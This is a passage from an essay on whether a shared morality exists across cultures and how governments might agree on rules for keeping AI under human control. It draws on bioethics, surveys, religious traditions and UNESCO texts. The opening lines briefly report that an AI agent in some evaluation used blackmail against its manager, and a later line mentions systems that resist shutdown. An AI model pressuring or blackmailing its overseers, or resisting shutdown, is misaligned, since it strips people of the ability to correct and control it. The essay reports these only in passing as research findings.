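Anthropic asks Claude to refuse harmful orders and object openly to bad decisions, but not to resist human oversight. None of these constitutions contains that combination. The totals in the table can't show whether it would work, because an agent that politely asked its manager to reconsider and then accepted the answer got the same score as the one that used blackmail.

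## Whether there is a morality common to all cultures

Anthropic tells Claude to distrust any conclusion that conflicts with norms most people accept, and Beauchamp and Childress say that the four principles come from a morality that all morally committed people share. Both ideas require such norms to exist. Whether they do depends partly on what people must have in common to share a morality.

### Four things people can share

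Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that her brother, who works in the same building, has faked a safety test. She tells a friend at work. They mean the same things by "honesty" and "loyalty", and both believe that lying is wrong and that people should stand by their families. But the engineer wants to keep quiet because she thinks family comes first when these norms conflict. Her friend thinks honesty comes first if strangers could get hurt, and that she should therefore report the test.

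They share moral words and basic norms, but they rank those norms differently and disagree about what she should do. Here the disagreement comes from the ranking, but a person's ranking doesn't determine their verdict by itself. Another colleague might agree that honesty comes first and still advise her to keep quiet, because he believes the company is about to repeat the test anyway. Her aunt might put family above everything and still tell her to report her brother, because she thinks he will be in worse trouble if someone else finds out.

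People can use the same moral words without sharing the same norms. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* (Christen, Ineichen and Tanner, 2014) cites a study of communication with Muslim parents, which concluded that people who disagree may feel committed to principles that sound alike but are quite different.

### Two theories of common morality

As Christen and colleagues report, Beauchamp and Childress describe the common morality as norms "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact". Examples include keeping promises and not lying, stealing, or killing innocent people. Beauchamp and Childress think these norms apply to everyone, unlike the special rules of a religion or profession.

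Beauchamp and Childress added the idea of a common morality to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* only in the fourth edition, in 1994. In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) describes the change as an attempt to borrow a key idea from their harshest critics, Bernard Gert, Danner Clouser and Charles Culver. Gert and his colleagues found this ironic, since they had been using common morality to attack the four principles.

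Gert's version has much more structure. He thinks of morality as a public system, meaning that everyone it applies to knows what it forbids, requires and encourages. Its rules forbid causing harm, for example by killing or deceiving people. Anyone can obey these rules all the time and towards everybody, and a person who breaks one without an adequate reason is liable to punishment. The system also contains ideals, which encourage people to prevent or relieve harm, for example by working for Oxfam, but don't require them to. Nobody can follow an ideal impartially, because nobody can help everyone.

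This distinction matters a great deal for catastrophic harm. A company that causes a catastrophe breaks a moral rule, but a government that could have stopped the company may only have failed to live up to an ideal. But Gert recognises duties that come with particular roles, so a regulator whose job was to stop such companies would have no excuse. A foreign government might have an excuse, even though preventing a global catastrophe could well require its help.

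Beauchamp and Childress reply that morality also requires some helping. They point out that Gert accepted a duty to help a child who collapses in your arms. Annoni thinks this reply is unfair, because Gert made only that one exception, for cases where helping requires almost no sacrifice and prevents death or severe harm. The exception would probably cover a government that could prevent a catastrophe with a phone call, but not one that would have to give up a profitable industry.

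Gert's system also includes a procedure for deciding cases. The first step is to describe the case using only features that every moral agent could understand. "He faked a safety evaluation" becomes something like "he deceived people about whether a thing might hurt them". The next step is to ask what would happen if everyone knew that people were allowed to act this way in such a case. The act is strongly justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree.

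The engineer's silence does badly on this test. Hardly anyone would want it publicly known that people are allowed to conceal faked safety tests to protect their relatives, because then nobody could trust a safety test. But cases often remain controversial after people apply the procedure. Gert and his colleagues accept that equally informed, impartial and rational people can still disagree because they rank values, estimate probabilities or interpret the rules differently. So even under the more ambitious theory, people would share norms and a way of arguing, but not necessarily the same ranking of values or the same verdicts.

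### From common morality to the four principles

The argument that the four principles have authority over everyone goes roughly like this:

1. In every culture, everyone who is committed to morality accepts certain norms.
2. Norms that all these people accept are binding on everyone.
3. The four principles are among these norms, or sum them up.
4. So the four principles are binding on everyone, whatever their culture.

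The philosopher and physician Tristram Engelhardt would have disputed the first premise. He used the term "moral strangers" for people who share too little moral ground to settle their disputes by argument. He thought they could still live together peacefully through agreements whose authority comes from consent rather than from a common morality. Annoni notes that if principlists accepted this view, the four principles would become just one possible result of people's deliberations, and nothing would stop a community from choosing different ones.

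Engelhardt's view is most convincing about how people rank values and judge cases. People who can't settle a dispute about abortion by argument can usually agree that murder is wrong. The engineer and her friend are moral strangers in Engelhardt's sense when they discuss her brother, but not when they discuss lying in general.

The bioethicist Leigh Turner has attacked the first premise more directly, doubting that history and anthropology support a universal morality. One reason for doubt is that lists of universal norms often include some that seem specific to certain societies. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* describes common morality as principles that most people accept. Its examples include not stealing and not punishing the innocent, but also paying your taxes, obeying the law "(at least in democracies)" and having a right to free speech, although many societies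 have never had taxes or democracy.

Robert Baker, a philosopher and historian of medical ethics, published another critique of common-morality theory in 2022. The theory is hard to reconcile with how much moral opinion has changed over time. For example, thoughtful people in many societies once defended slavery. Beauchamp and Childress could answer that these people accepted the right norms but failed to apply them to everyone. That may be true, but if people can accept a norm against harming the innocent and still own slaves, sharing the norm doesn't protect people very much.

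A different problem with the second premise is that a belief can be common and wrong. *Ethical universality in medicine* objects that common-morality theory treats a norm's popularity as evidence for it without explaining why popular beliefs should tend to be right. Beauchamp and Childress think people should revise their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, a process called reflective equilibrium, so they don't simply accept whatever is popular.

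Annoni replies that this process has no standard of impartiality. If doctors do all the revising, they may end up with principles that suit doctors. Annoni's example is the World Medical Association's revised code of ethics, which was written and approved mainly by the profession it regulates.

But the second premise matters less for joint action than for philosophy. Two governments that both accept a norm can base a treaty on it without first proving it true.

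Gert and his colleagues would reject the third premise. They think only non-maleficence works as a proper moral rule. Respect for autonomy combines a rule against deceiving and coercing people with an ideal of helping them to make good decisions, and beneficence mixes rules and ideals in a similar way. They say the principle of justice doesn't even settle what is fair. They also think this vagueness had a purpose, which was to let the commissioners who wrote the Belmont Report agree on principles by leaving out the details that would have divided them.

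Christen and colleagues tested the third premise by asking 317 students and professionals in Switzerland to rate 14 values that matter in medicine on four scales meant to capture different aspects of morality. Another 247 people rated 14 values from business and finance. If the principles belong to a common morality, people should rate them as highly moral in both fields. But the values corresponding to the four principles got lower ratings than other values on several of the scales. Christen and colleagues suggest this may be partly because teachers present the principles as things to balance against one another.

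The survey is only weak evidence against the premise. It measured how moral a value seems to people, not whether they accept it. The examples may also have affected the ratings. Those for non-maleficence included refraining from risky treatment that is unlikely to work, which sounds as much like competence as morality. And a survey in one country can't show what different cultures share.

Annoni proposes dropping the third premise. Bioethics would rest on something like Gert's public system, and the four principles would help describe the extra duties that people take on when they become doctors. This fits what Beauchamp and Childress say about their work, since they have never claimed to offer a general theory of morality. Annoni leaves open whether the two approaches can be combined.

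If they can, the result is unwelcome for AI ethics. A doctor would owe patients beneficence because of her role, but Mittelstadt pointed out that AI developers have no comparable role. The rule against causing harm would already apply to developers, but someone would have to work out what they owe the public and persuade them to accept it before the full set of principles applied.

### Could any evidence refute the theory?

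If researchers found a warlord who saw nothing wrong with killing innocent people, a defender of common morality could say that he isn't committed to morality, so his opinion doesn't count. But if being committed to morality just means accepting the norms, the theory amounts only to the claim that people who accept the norms accept them, which would be true even if only one person on Earth did.

Beauchamp evidently wants to claim more than this. According to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, he says researchers can test whether the four principles are part of a cross-cultural morality and has invited them to try, but offers no systematic data himself.

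A fair test must identify morally committed people without mentioning the norms in question. For example, researchers could count someone as committed if he sometimes gives up something he wants because he thinks taking it would be wrong. The warlord might well qualify, perhaps because he refuses bribes to betray an ally, and then he would be a real counterexample. Alternatively, researchers could select people who accept one norm, such as that promises are binding, and test whether they accept the others, such as the norm against killing.

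They could also survey everyone and report the percentage who accept each norm. A norm accepted by 97% of people in every country would be common enough for most practical purposes, though not universal. This weaker claim is easier to test than Beauchamp and Childress's, and an international agreement doesn't need the stronger one.

The choice of filter also affects how we interpret the past. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study would pass most independent tests of moral commitment. Excluding them because of what they did would assume the conclusion. If we include them, the most likely explanation is that they agreed that doctors shouldn't harm their patients but didn't think this rule protected the men in the study.

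### Seven rules in sixty societies

The best-known evidence for universal norms comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

- helping kin
- helping your group
- reciprocating, which includes both returning favours and taking revenge
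- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting what others already possess.

They predicted that no culture would regard any of these as morally bad in itself. To check, they examined anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world. Wherever these accounts recorded a moral judgment of one of the behaviours, it was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in every region.

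In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry claims that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The study is good evidence for this if "code" means a set of basic norms. But it didn't measure how people rank the norms, and the theory predicts that they will conflict. Curry and colleagues give the example of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. They say that people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it interferes with a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

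That qualification is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If an anthropologist found a society that condemned loyalty, a supporter of the theory could look for some larger cooperation that the loyalty had damaged. To avoid this, researchers would have to say in advance which cooperation counts as larger. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and the moral ideas about purity that go with it.

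The seven rules don't match the four principles very well. Dividing resources fairly is part of justice, and helping your family and group is a limited kind of beneficence. But deferring to superiors can easily conflict with respect for autonomy, and none of the seven is a general rule against harming outsiders.

Curry and colleagues cite earlier research in which 90 of the 168 societies with data considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and 38 of them considered it a moral duty. In another sample, 77 of 83 societies had at least moderate loyalty to the local community. A soldier who takes part in a massacre may be brave, obedient and loyal to his group. So the norms with the strongest evidence of universality are not the ones that would do most to protect humanity as a whole.

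There is also a little evidence that people in different cultures rank wrongs similarly. The supplement to the article by Curry and colleagues describes a study in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated the seriousness of antisocial offences. Respondents across the six countries generally agreed on how the offences ranked and how much official punishment was appropriate. That is more agreement than the phrase "moral strangers" suggests. But it's easier to agree that one crime is worse than another than to agree on what to do when avoiding one wrong means committing another.

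### Forty million verdicts on car crashes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website to judge cases in which a self-driving car was about to crash. Visitors chose which of two outcomes they preferred. In one scenario, staying on course would kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers, one of them a boy. Nine factors varied across the scenarios, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. The website gathered 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

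The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves, and dividing them by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

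Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The method would have sorted the countries into clusters even if they had disagreed only slightly, so the clusters alone don't show that there are three moralities. That depends on how big the differences are and whether they change anyone's verdict. MIT News reports that people in Southern countries had a stronger preference for sparing the young than people elsewhere, especially those in Eastern countries. Despite this difference in strength, many people in both groups would still make the same choice.

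The public and a group of experts disagreed more sharply. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that human life should come before animal life, and most of the website's visitors agreed. But the commission also said that cars must not distinguish between people by age, while sparing younger people was one of the most widely shared preferences in the study. If the commission was right, nobody should act on that preference.

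The participants chose to play an online game, so they aren't representative of their countries. The game also told them exactly who would die in each outcome, whereas people deciding about advanced AI have to choose between uncertain risks. Still, the preference for saving more lives is relevant to catastrophic harm, because it suggests that people in very different places think the number of deaths matters when everything else is equal.

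### How people in four countries rank AI principles

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how people rank ethical principles for AI. The researchers took the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had counted in AI guidelines and asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems. Each person made eleven choices between two systems, and each system had four of the principles as features. Some people chose a system for medical treatment, some for a bank loan and some for education.

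This method reveals more about priorities than asking people whether they approve of privacy, since almost everyone would say yes. Overall, privacy ranked first, justice and fairness second, transparency third, non-maleficence fifth, beneficence eighth, and freedom and autonomy ninth.

The table gives the weight of some of these principles in three of the countries. (The Americans were close to the overall average.) A weight of 0.361 means that having the principle as a feature raised the odds of someone choosing the system by about 43%, and a weight of 0.039 means an increase of about 4%.

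| Principle | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.229 | 0.076 | 0.372 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.223 | 0.141 | 0.172 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.196 | 0.039 | 0.361 |
| Transparency | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.216 |
| Beneficence | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.023 | −0.053 | 0.096 |

Almost all the Chinese weights in the table are lower than the others, which is what you would expect if more of the Chinese participants had clicked at random, so the table is not good evidence that Chinese people don't mind being harmed. Carroll and colleagues classify 47% of all participants as "ethically disengaged", because they showed almost no preference except a slight one for responsibility, and the Chinese participants were especially likely to be in this group. Carroll and colleagues think these people may trust institutions to oversee AI, but bored participants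 would produce much the same numbers. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment website, so the difference may be partly due to who signed up.

However, random clicking can't easily explain why non-maleficence ranked second out of eleven in Australia and seventh in China. Its exact rank in China is uncertain because there were only 205 Chinese participants, but the result is some evidence that people who recognise the same principles prioritise them differently.

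Priorities also changed with the situation. The weight of non-maleficence roughly doubled when people were choosing a medical system, presumably because they could imagine a bad one hurting them. They were not asked to think about a catastrophe, which might raise the weight further.

### What a norm against mass killing settles

None of these studies asked people about mass killing or about AI that could cause it. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi did ask about existential harm from AI, but only in the United States and Britain. Still, there is good reason to think that nearly everyone accepts a norm against mass killing. With very rare exceptions, people who organise massacres hide them or claim that the victims were about to attack. They would have little reason to do this if they expected the rest of the world to approve.

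This norm is enough to condemn some things outright, such as a plan to build an AI system that will kill millions of people. It also limits the excuses people can give. A company accused of risking millions of lives can't reply that people in its culture have a different view of this. It has to say that the risk is tiny, that the benefits justify it, or that somebody else is responsible, and outsiders can then ask for evidence.

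Most decisions about AI are harder, because no one intends to kill anybody and a norm against killing doesn't determine how much risk is too much. People who accept the norm may specify it differently, and may also disagree about the facts or what else matters.

Suppose two governments both want to minimise expected deaths in the earlier example, where delaying an AI system for a year would lead to 2 million deaths. The more worried government thinks the delay would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, saving 8 million lives in expectation. The more relaxed government thinks it would lower the chance by only 1 in 100,000, saving 80,000. The first should support the delay and the second should oppose it, although they share the same words, norms and ranking. In principle, better evidence about the system could lead them to agree.

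Now suppose a government accepts the worried government's estimate but refuses to let foreigners decide what its companies may build. It agrees that mass killing is wrong, and it may even agree that the delay would save lives, but it cares more about its independence. More safety tests won't change its mind, because it already believes the results. The other governments would have to offer it something it wants, or find a form of delay it could impose on its own companies without taking orders from anyone.

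## Agreeing on rules while disagreeing about reasons

In 1947 UNESCO asked philosophers around the world what human rights could be based on. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain later described a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why.

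The following year, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Its drafters included Peng-chun Chang, a Chinese diplomat who drew on Confucian ideas, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian philosopher. Chang and Malik disagreed about where rights come from, and the drafters left both God and nature out of the final version.

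Governments might agree on rules for AI in the same way, without first settling whether a common morality exists. How well the agreement held would depend partly on what they did with their reasons.

### Three ways to agree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a free society could stay united when its citizens would never agree about God or the purpose of life. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same principles of justice for its own moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith is worthless unless people come to it freely. A follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people learn how to live by trying different ways.

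Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from secretly breaking an agreement but has a 30% chance of getting caught and losing 40. Its expected loss is 12, so it keeps the agreement. If it becomes more powerful and other countries can make it lose only 30, its expected loss falls to 9 and it cheats. A government that also had a moral objection to cheating, worth 3 on the same scale, would still keep the agreement.

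Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the decision. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Three judges might all order a factory to pay for poisoning a river, one to deter other factories, another to protect the property of people downstream, and a third because an earlier court did the same. Rawls's citizens agree on fairly abstract principles, whereas Sunstein's judges agree on a specific ruling without settling the abstract questions.

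Sunstein also described the reverse, an incompletely *specified* agreement, in which people accept a general statement but disagree about what follows from it. Gillon's common moral language mostly produces agreements of this kind. For example, his two doctors both oppose unjust killing but disagree about embryos.

Some scholars of AI policy want to use incompletely theorised agreements to reconcile people who worry about AI's present harms with people who worry about extinction. Both groups could support limits on AI that manipulates public opinion. The first group would want to protect today's voters, while the second might fear that a few people with that power could impose their values on every later generation. These scholars think such agreements suit urgent problems and disputes that nobody will resolve soon.

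They also admit that such agreements are brittle. The parties never explored their reasons, so nobody knows which new question will divide them. An agreement has to concern something concrete, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests. If people agree only that developers should be "responsible", they discourage further argument without telling anyone what to do.

Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with people marching in Prague in 1989, carrying signs with the words "Truth" and "Justice". Watching from abroad, Walzer understood at once that they wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily. He calls this the thin meaning of the words. To design a health service, the marchers would have needed a much thicker idea of justice, shaped by local history and habits, that an American might not have shared.

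Walzer thinks the thick morality comes first. People grow up with complete moralities that turn out to overlap, rather than starting from a universal minimum and adding local details. They usually notice the overlap in a crisis. So thin morality is good for recognising an outrage in another country, but Walzer doesn't expect it to settle how to run a health service or an AI company.

### One rule and five traditions

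Followers of very different traditions could find reasons to support the rule "do not build an AI system that humans cannot control", and some could find reasons to resist it. We can't infer from this how many of them would accept those reasons, and every tradition has its own fierce disputes.

Ubuntu is an ethical outlook from southern Africa, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets it to mean that right actions honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care about each other's good. Developers who build something uncontrollable violate such relationships before anyone gets hurt, because they risk their neighbours' lives without treating them as partners. The community also can't call the system to account afterwards. But Sabelo Mhlambi, who applied ubuntu to AI in 2020, was troubled by how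 few people already control the data and resources behind it. Someone who shares his concern may find the rule too weak, because a handful of companies could obey it and still dominate everyone else.

A Confucian could start with Mencius, who argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Mencius also thought that a ruler who tramples on benevolence loses his claim to rule and his people may remove him, but nobody could remove an uncontrollable machine. However, the Confucian ideal is a sage who leads by virtue, and people are supposed to follow a sage, not control him. If an AI were wiser and kinder than any official, human control might look like letting the worse govern the better. A Confucian could reply that people become good by carrying out their responsibilities as parents, neighbours and officials, and that even the wisest machine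 would stop them from growing if it took over those responsibilities.

Buddhists trace suffering to craving and delusion, and people who race to get rich from a system they don't understand seem to show both. The precept against killing also supports the rule. But a Buddhist may think the wish to control everything is a kind of craving too. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that the ideal machine would be enlightened, combining technical with ethical excellence. Such a machine might be safer outside human control than an obedient one owned by greedy people, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is enlightened.

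Participants at an Asian bioethics conference in March 2025 doubted that anyone could keep the rule. In the Eubios Ethics Institute's *Bangkok Declaration on the Social, Legal and Ethical Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they wrote that the development of AI "cannot be prevented" and claimed a consensus that AI will eventually evolve beyond human direction. They also ranked consciousness, empathy and ethical judgement above "mere Homo sapiens' survival instincts". They still recommended human-in-the-loop controls, which is consistent if people should control AI for as long as they can. But someone who thinks the loss of control is inevitable has little reason to sign a promise that it will never happen, and may prefer to work on giving AI good values, which the participants also recommended. The claimed consensus is doubtful, because people who want to ban uncontrollable AI presumably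 think a ban could work.

Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI and the human person on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. In *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, an opinion essay for The Hastings Center, Gregory Kaebnick writes that Leo XIV doesn't think AI is "inherently evil" but denies that it can be morally neutral, and calls it idolatry to treat AI as a replacement for God. The participants in Bangkok also listed the rejection of AI idolatry among the principles that faiths share. A Catholic can support the rule because people answer to God for what they make and can't hand that responsibility to a machine. But she would add that even a perfectly obedient system can degrade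 people if its owners use it that way.

Liberals who start from individual rights can probably justify the rule most directly. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that people can't enjoy any right unless they are secure against common threats such as violence. An uncontrollable AI could threaten everyone's security, and voters couldn't remove it from power. But liberals also value freedom of research and distrust officials who claim emergency powers. They would want to know who decides that a system is uncontrollable and whether its developer can appeal.

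### Where the reasons pull apart

Suppose a company builds a system that runs a country's hospitals, electricity and food supply. It works well. Only ten people, all engineers at the company, can switch it off.

Humans technically control this system, so the company has kept the rule. Yet followers of all five traditions could object, and they would suggest different remedies. The table reduces each tradition to a single line of thought.

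| Tradition | Who should be able to switch it off | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | People who answer to the communities affected | The owners use it to dominate others |
| Confucian | Capable officials who care about the public | People no longer carry out their own responsibilities |
| Buddhist | People who aren't acting from greed | It feeds craving or causes suffering |
| Catholic | People who accept moral responsibility for it | It treats people as mere tools |
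| Liberal rights | Officials whom voters can remove and courts can restrain | The government uses it to spy on citizens |

If the government took the switch from the company, a Confucian who trusted its officials might be satisfied, while a liberal might worry more. Even a national government may not be enough. In an abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics, James Hughes uses the Buddhist teaching that there is no fixed self to argue for a democratic world federation. He thinks that if the boundary around the self is an illusion, so is the boundary around the nation. Someone who accepts this would see a switch in Washington or Beijing as belonging to only some humans, rather than to humanity as a whole.

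"Control" is as ambiguous as "humans". *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues in Shanghai (2026), proposes contracts between people and superintelligent AI. Software would detect ethical conflicts, suspend them and pass them to people for a decision. The paper also proposes using a logic with four values instead of two. Such a logic usually allows a statement to be true, false, both or neither, so a system could record that two duties contradict each other without immediately choosing between them.

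People would keep the final say, which sounds like control, but Yang and colleagues also want to move from one-way alignment to "co-contracting", in which the AI is a party to the contract. Anyone who thinks a controlled system shouldn't be negotiating will say this breaks the rule. Co-contracting might also fail in practice. Yang and colleagues warn that a contract made out of necessity, much like Rawls's modus vivendi, fails when one state becomes powerful enough to leave it. They hope a more positive kind of contract would avoid this, but a superintelligence might be powerful enough to leave that one too.

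People who want AI controlled for different good reasons can even support opposite policies. Kaebnick reports that the encyclical favours open intellectual property so that AI's power doesn't end up with a tiny, very rich group. If that included publishing the weights of powerful models, nobody could ever recall them, so the policy that spreads power most widely would also give up the most control. A Catholic who fears concentrated wealth and one who fears runaway machines could therefore cite the same encyclical to argue opposite sides.

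Tradition matters much less when people decide how sure developers must be that they can control a system. Their answers depend mainly on how much they trust the tests, and two Confucian engineers may disagree about the tests more than a Confucian and a Catholic do.

So the rule, as worded, only partly meets Rawls's aim. People from all five traditions can support it for their own moral reasons, but they aren't supporting quite the same rule. It works better as a thin warning, like the signs in Prague. The rule would have to be narrower to produce an agreement of Sunstein's kind, for example "stop training any system that has resisted shutdown in a test, until outside inspectors have found out why". Even the participants in Bangkok could accept that, since it doesn't require them to assume anything about who will be in control in a hundred years.

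### Human rights as a shared vocabulary

People who agree on rules without stating their reasons still need words for what they want to protect. UNESCO's member states have twice chosen the terms "human rights" and "human dignity".

UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in 2005. Its articles include the familiar duties about benefit and harm, autonomy, consent and justice, but they begin with dignity and rights. They also give the individual's interests and welfare priority over the sole interest of science or society. Under one article, people should respect cultural diversity but may not use it as an excuse to violate rights. Under another, they should give due regard to the effect of the life sciences on future generations. The declaration covers medicine, the life sciences and related technologies, so it applies to a diagnostic program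 but not to most advanced AI.

The 2021 recommendation on AI comes much closer to the rule about control. It says that people should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake, and that life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, go to AI systems. It calls for oversight by the public as well as by individual operators. It also describes every human as belonging to a greater whole that thrives when its parts do, an idea close to ubuntu. It advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality, whereas the participants in Bangkok expected some AI systems to become persons. None of these provisions forbids building an uncontrollable system, and the words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions.

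The main advantage of human rights is that it's clear who may complain and who has to answer. A person whose right to life is at risk has a claim against her government, and in many countries a court will hear it. This makes rights more demanding than "do no harm", a principle with no designated enforcer. But rights work best between a government and the people under its authority. A farmer in Mozambique can't easily sue over a training run in California, because her government isn't running it and the company never signed a human rights treaty. People who haven't been born have an even weaker claim.

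Critics also call human rights a Western export. Chang's role in the drafting partly answers this, but many of today's countries were still colonies in 1948 and had no vote. Their later agreement to UNESCO's texts is better evidence that they accept the vocabulary of human rights.

### Is dignity a useless concept?

UNESCO's 2005 declaration puts dignity first without defining it. The 2021 recommendation explains it as the intrinsic and equal worth of every human being, which is clearer but still doesn't specify what anyone should do.

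The bioethicist Ruth Macklin had complained about this kind of language in a 2003 *BMJ* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that when dignity has a clear meaning in medical ethics, it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy, so we can use those words instead. When people seem to mean something more, she said, they are usually repeating a slogan. The debate about assisted dying helps her case, because both sides appeal to dignity and are no closer to agreeing. Supporters say that a dignified death is one the patient chooses, while Catholic opponents say that killing a patient violates her dignity.

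Suzy Killmister replied in 2010 that the various uses of "dignity" share a common idea, the capacity to live by one's own standards and principles. This helps explain why humiliation is wrong even when it doesn't interfere with anyone's decisions. A nurse who leaves an old man half-dressed in a corridor may not have overruled any of his choices, but he can't live up to his own idea of how to appear in public. A newborn has no such standards, though, so the definition doesn't support UNESCO's claim that *every* human being has dignity. A Catholic can explain that claim by saying that every human is made in God's image, but other people may use the same word without accepting that explanation.

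Dignity adds least to the rule about AI when the danger is mass death, because non-maleficence is enough to condemn killing millions of people. It adds more in a peaceful case, such as one where an AI keeps everyone healthy and entertained and makes every public decision, and most people have gladly accepted it. Nobody dies, and few people have had their choices overruled. The 2021 recommendation says that no one should be harmed or *subordinated* by AI, and "subordinated" seems to describe what is troubling here. But people also disagree most about what dignity means in cases like this, since someone who enjoys being looked after may not feel subordinated.

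Kaebnick's response to the encyclical suggests that people can do without a theory of dignity for some purposes. A founder of AGI House, a home for software developers in Silicon Valley, said that AI "displaces God". Kaebnick responds with Plato's question of whether things are good because God chooses them, or God chooses them because they are good. Believers can answer that God and goodness are inseparable. Nobody can say this about AI, because we can easily imagine an AI choosing something terrible. So we have to decide what is good on other grounds and regulate AI accordingly, even if it becomes as powerful as a god.

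He reaches the pope's practical conclusion without using the pope's theology, which is the kind of agreement Rawls hoped for. His argument also works against people who say AI is coming anyway. If they mean only that nobody can stop it, he replies, the sensible response might be to flee. They need a separate argument to show that we should welcome it. But he doesn't say in his essay what the good is, so he gives regulators a reason to act without telling them which systems to forbid.

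### A language that depends on power

In *Absolutely Essential*, Jonathan Moreno describes bioethics as both a product and an important part of the order that countries built after the Second World War, with its open markets, liberal democracy and multilateral organisations. His slides for a 2026 talk, the University of Miami's *Absolutely Essential*, also count the bodies that deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as part of that order. If the order is collapsing, as Moreno fears, the shared moral language may lose its force just when people want to use it for AI.

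In the MIT Press Reader interview *Bioethics Was Forged in Horror. It Can Be Lost the Same Way*, Moreno says Germany had very good guidelines on human experiments by 1931, but the Nazis ignored them. Bioethics today has no formal means of enforcement either, and he sees no prospect of one. He thinks international law came from "prudence in light of harsh experience", not human goodness.

The German example shows that good principles are useless if the people in power don't care about them, but not that only liberal governments can care. The Tuskegee study lasted until 1972 in the country that led the liberal order, and an authoritarian ruler has a strong selfish reason to oppose AI that nobody can control, since he would lose control too. If the liberal order weakens, I expect autonomy and justice to suffer first, because they protect individuals against the powerful. A ban on uncontrollable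 AI might survive on prudence alone, but only as a modus vivendi that lasts while breaking it looks too dangerous. Governments would also find it harder to check on one another without working international bodies.

In a talk summarised in the National University of Singapore's *Absolutely Essential*, Moreno said that a second Cold War would shape bioethics as the first had.

### Principles that paralyse

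Roger Chung of the Chinese University of Hong Kong makes a different criticism in his abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics. He says that abstract principles and cost-benefit calculations omit fear, grief, trust and hope, and so often leave people facing existential threats "paralyzed or polarized". He proposes metaphors based on the body, which everyone has. Eyes and lenses stand for seeing other perspectives, muscles for balancing urgent trade-offs, ears for listening humbly to the people affected, and the brain and heart for combining reason with emotion.

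He is right that principles can paralyse people, as the strong precautionary principle does when they take it literally. His metaphors might also improve a meeting. For example, an official who thinks of herself as having ears may pay more attention to a nurse in Maputo.

But metaphors are vaguer than the principles they are supposed to help, and they don't help us decide who should control the off switch. They also depend on culture. The classical Chinese word *xin* covers both heart and mind, so a reader of Mencius may wonder why Chung treats the brain and heart as separate.

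Anders Sandberg, in an abstract for the same conference, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. To prevent a catastrophe, people have to recognise the period when action is still possible and would make a difference, and he says they need better instruments for recognising it more than they need better principles. His view fits disputes about the size of a risk, but not the case of a government that believes the warnings and cares more about its independence.

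Oliver Feeney adds that political hostility may hinder agreement even if the principles and facts are clear. He is writing about edited human embryos, but his point applies to AI too. When people identify strongly with political camps, public debate may produce only a "tribal consensus" within each camp. Rawls's consensus requires groups to be willing to accept a rule even if their opponents like it. Feeney thinks people may have to rebuild some civic friendship before they try to agree on anything else.

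### What vagueness gains and costs

A vague rule is easier to sign than a precise one, so a Catholic and a Confucian can join the same agreement. It can cover machines that nobody has invented yet. Critics can also quote it when a government that promised human control lets an algorithm operate a weapon, and the government must then at least explain itself.

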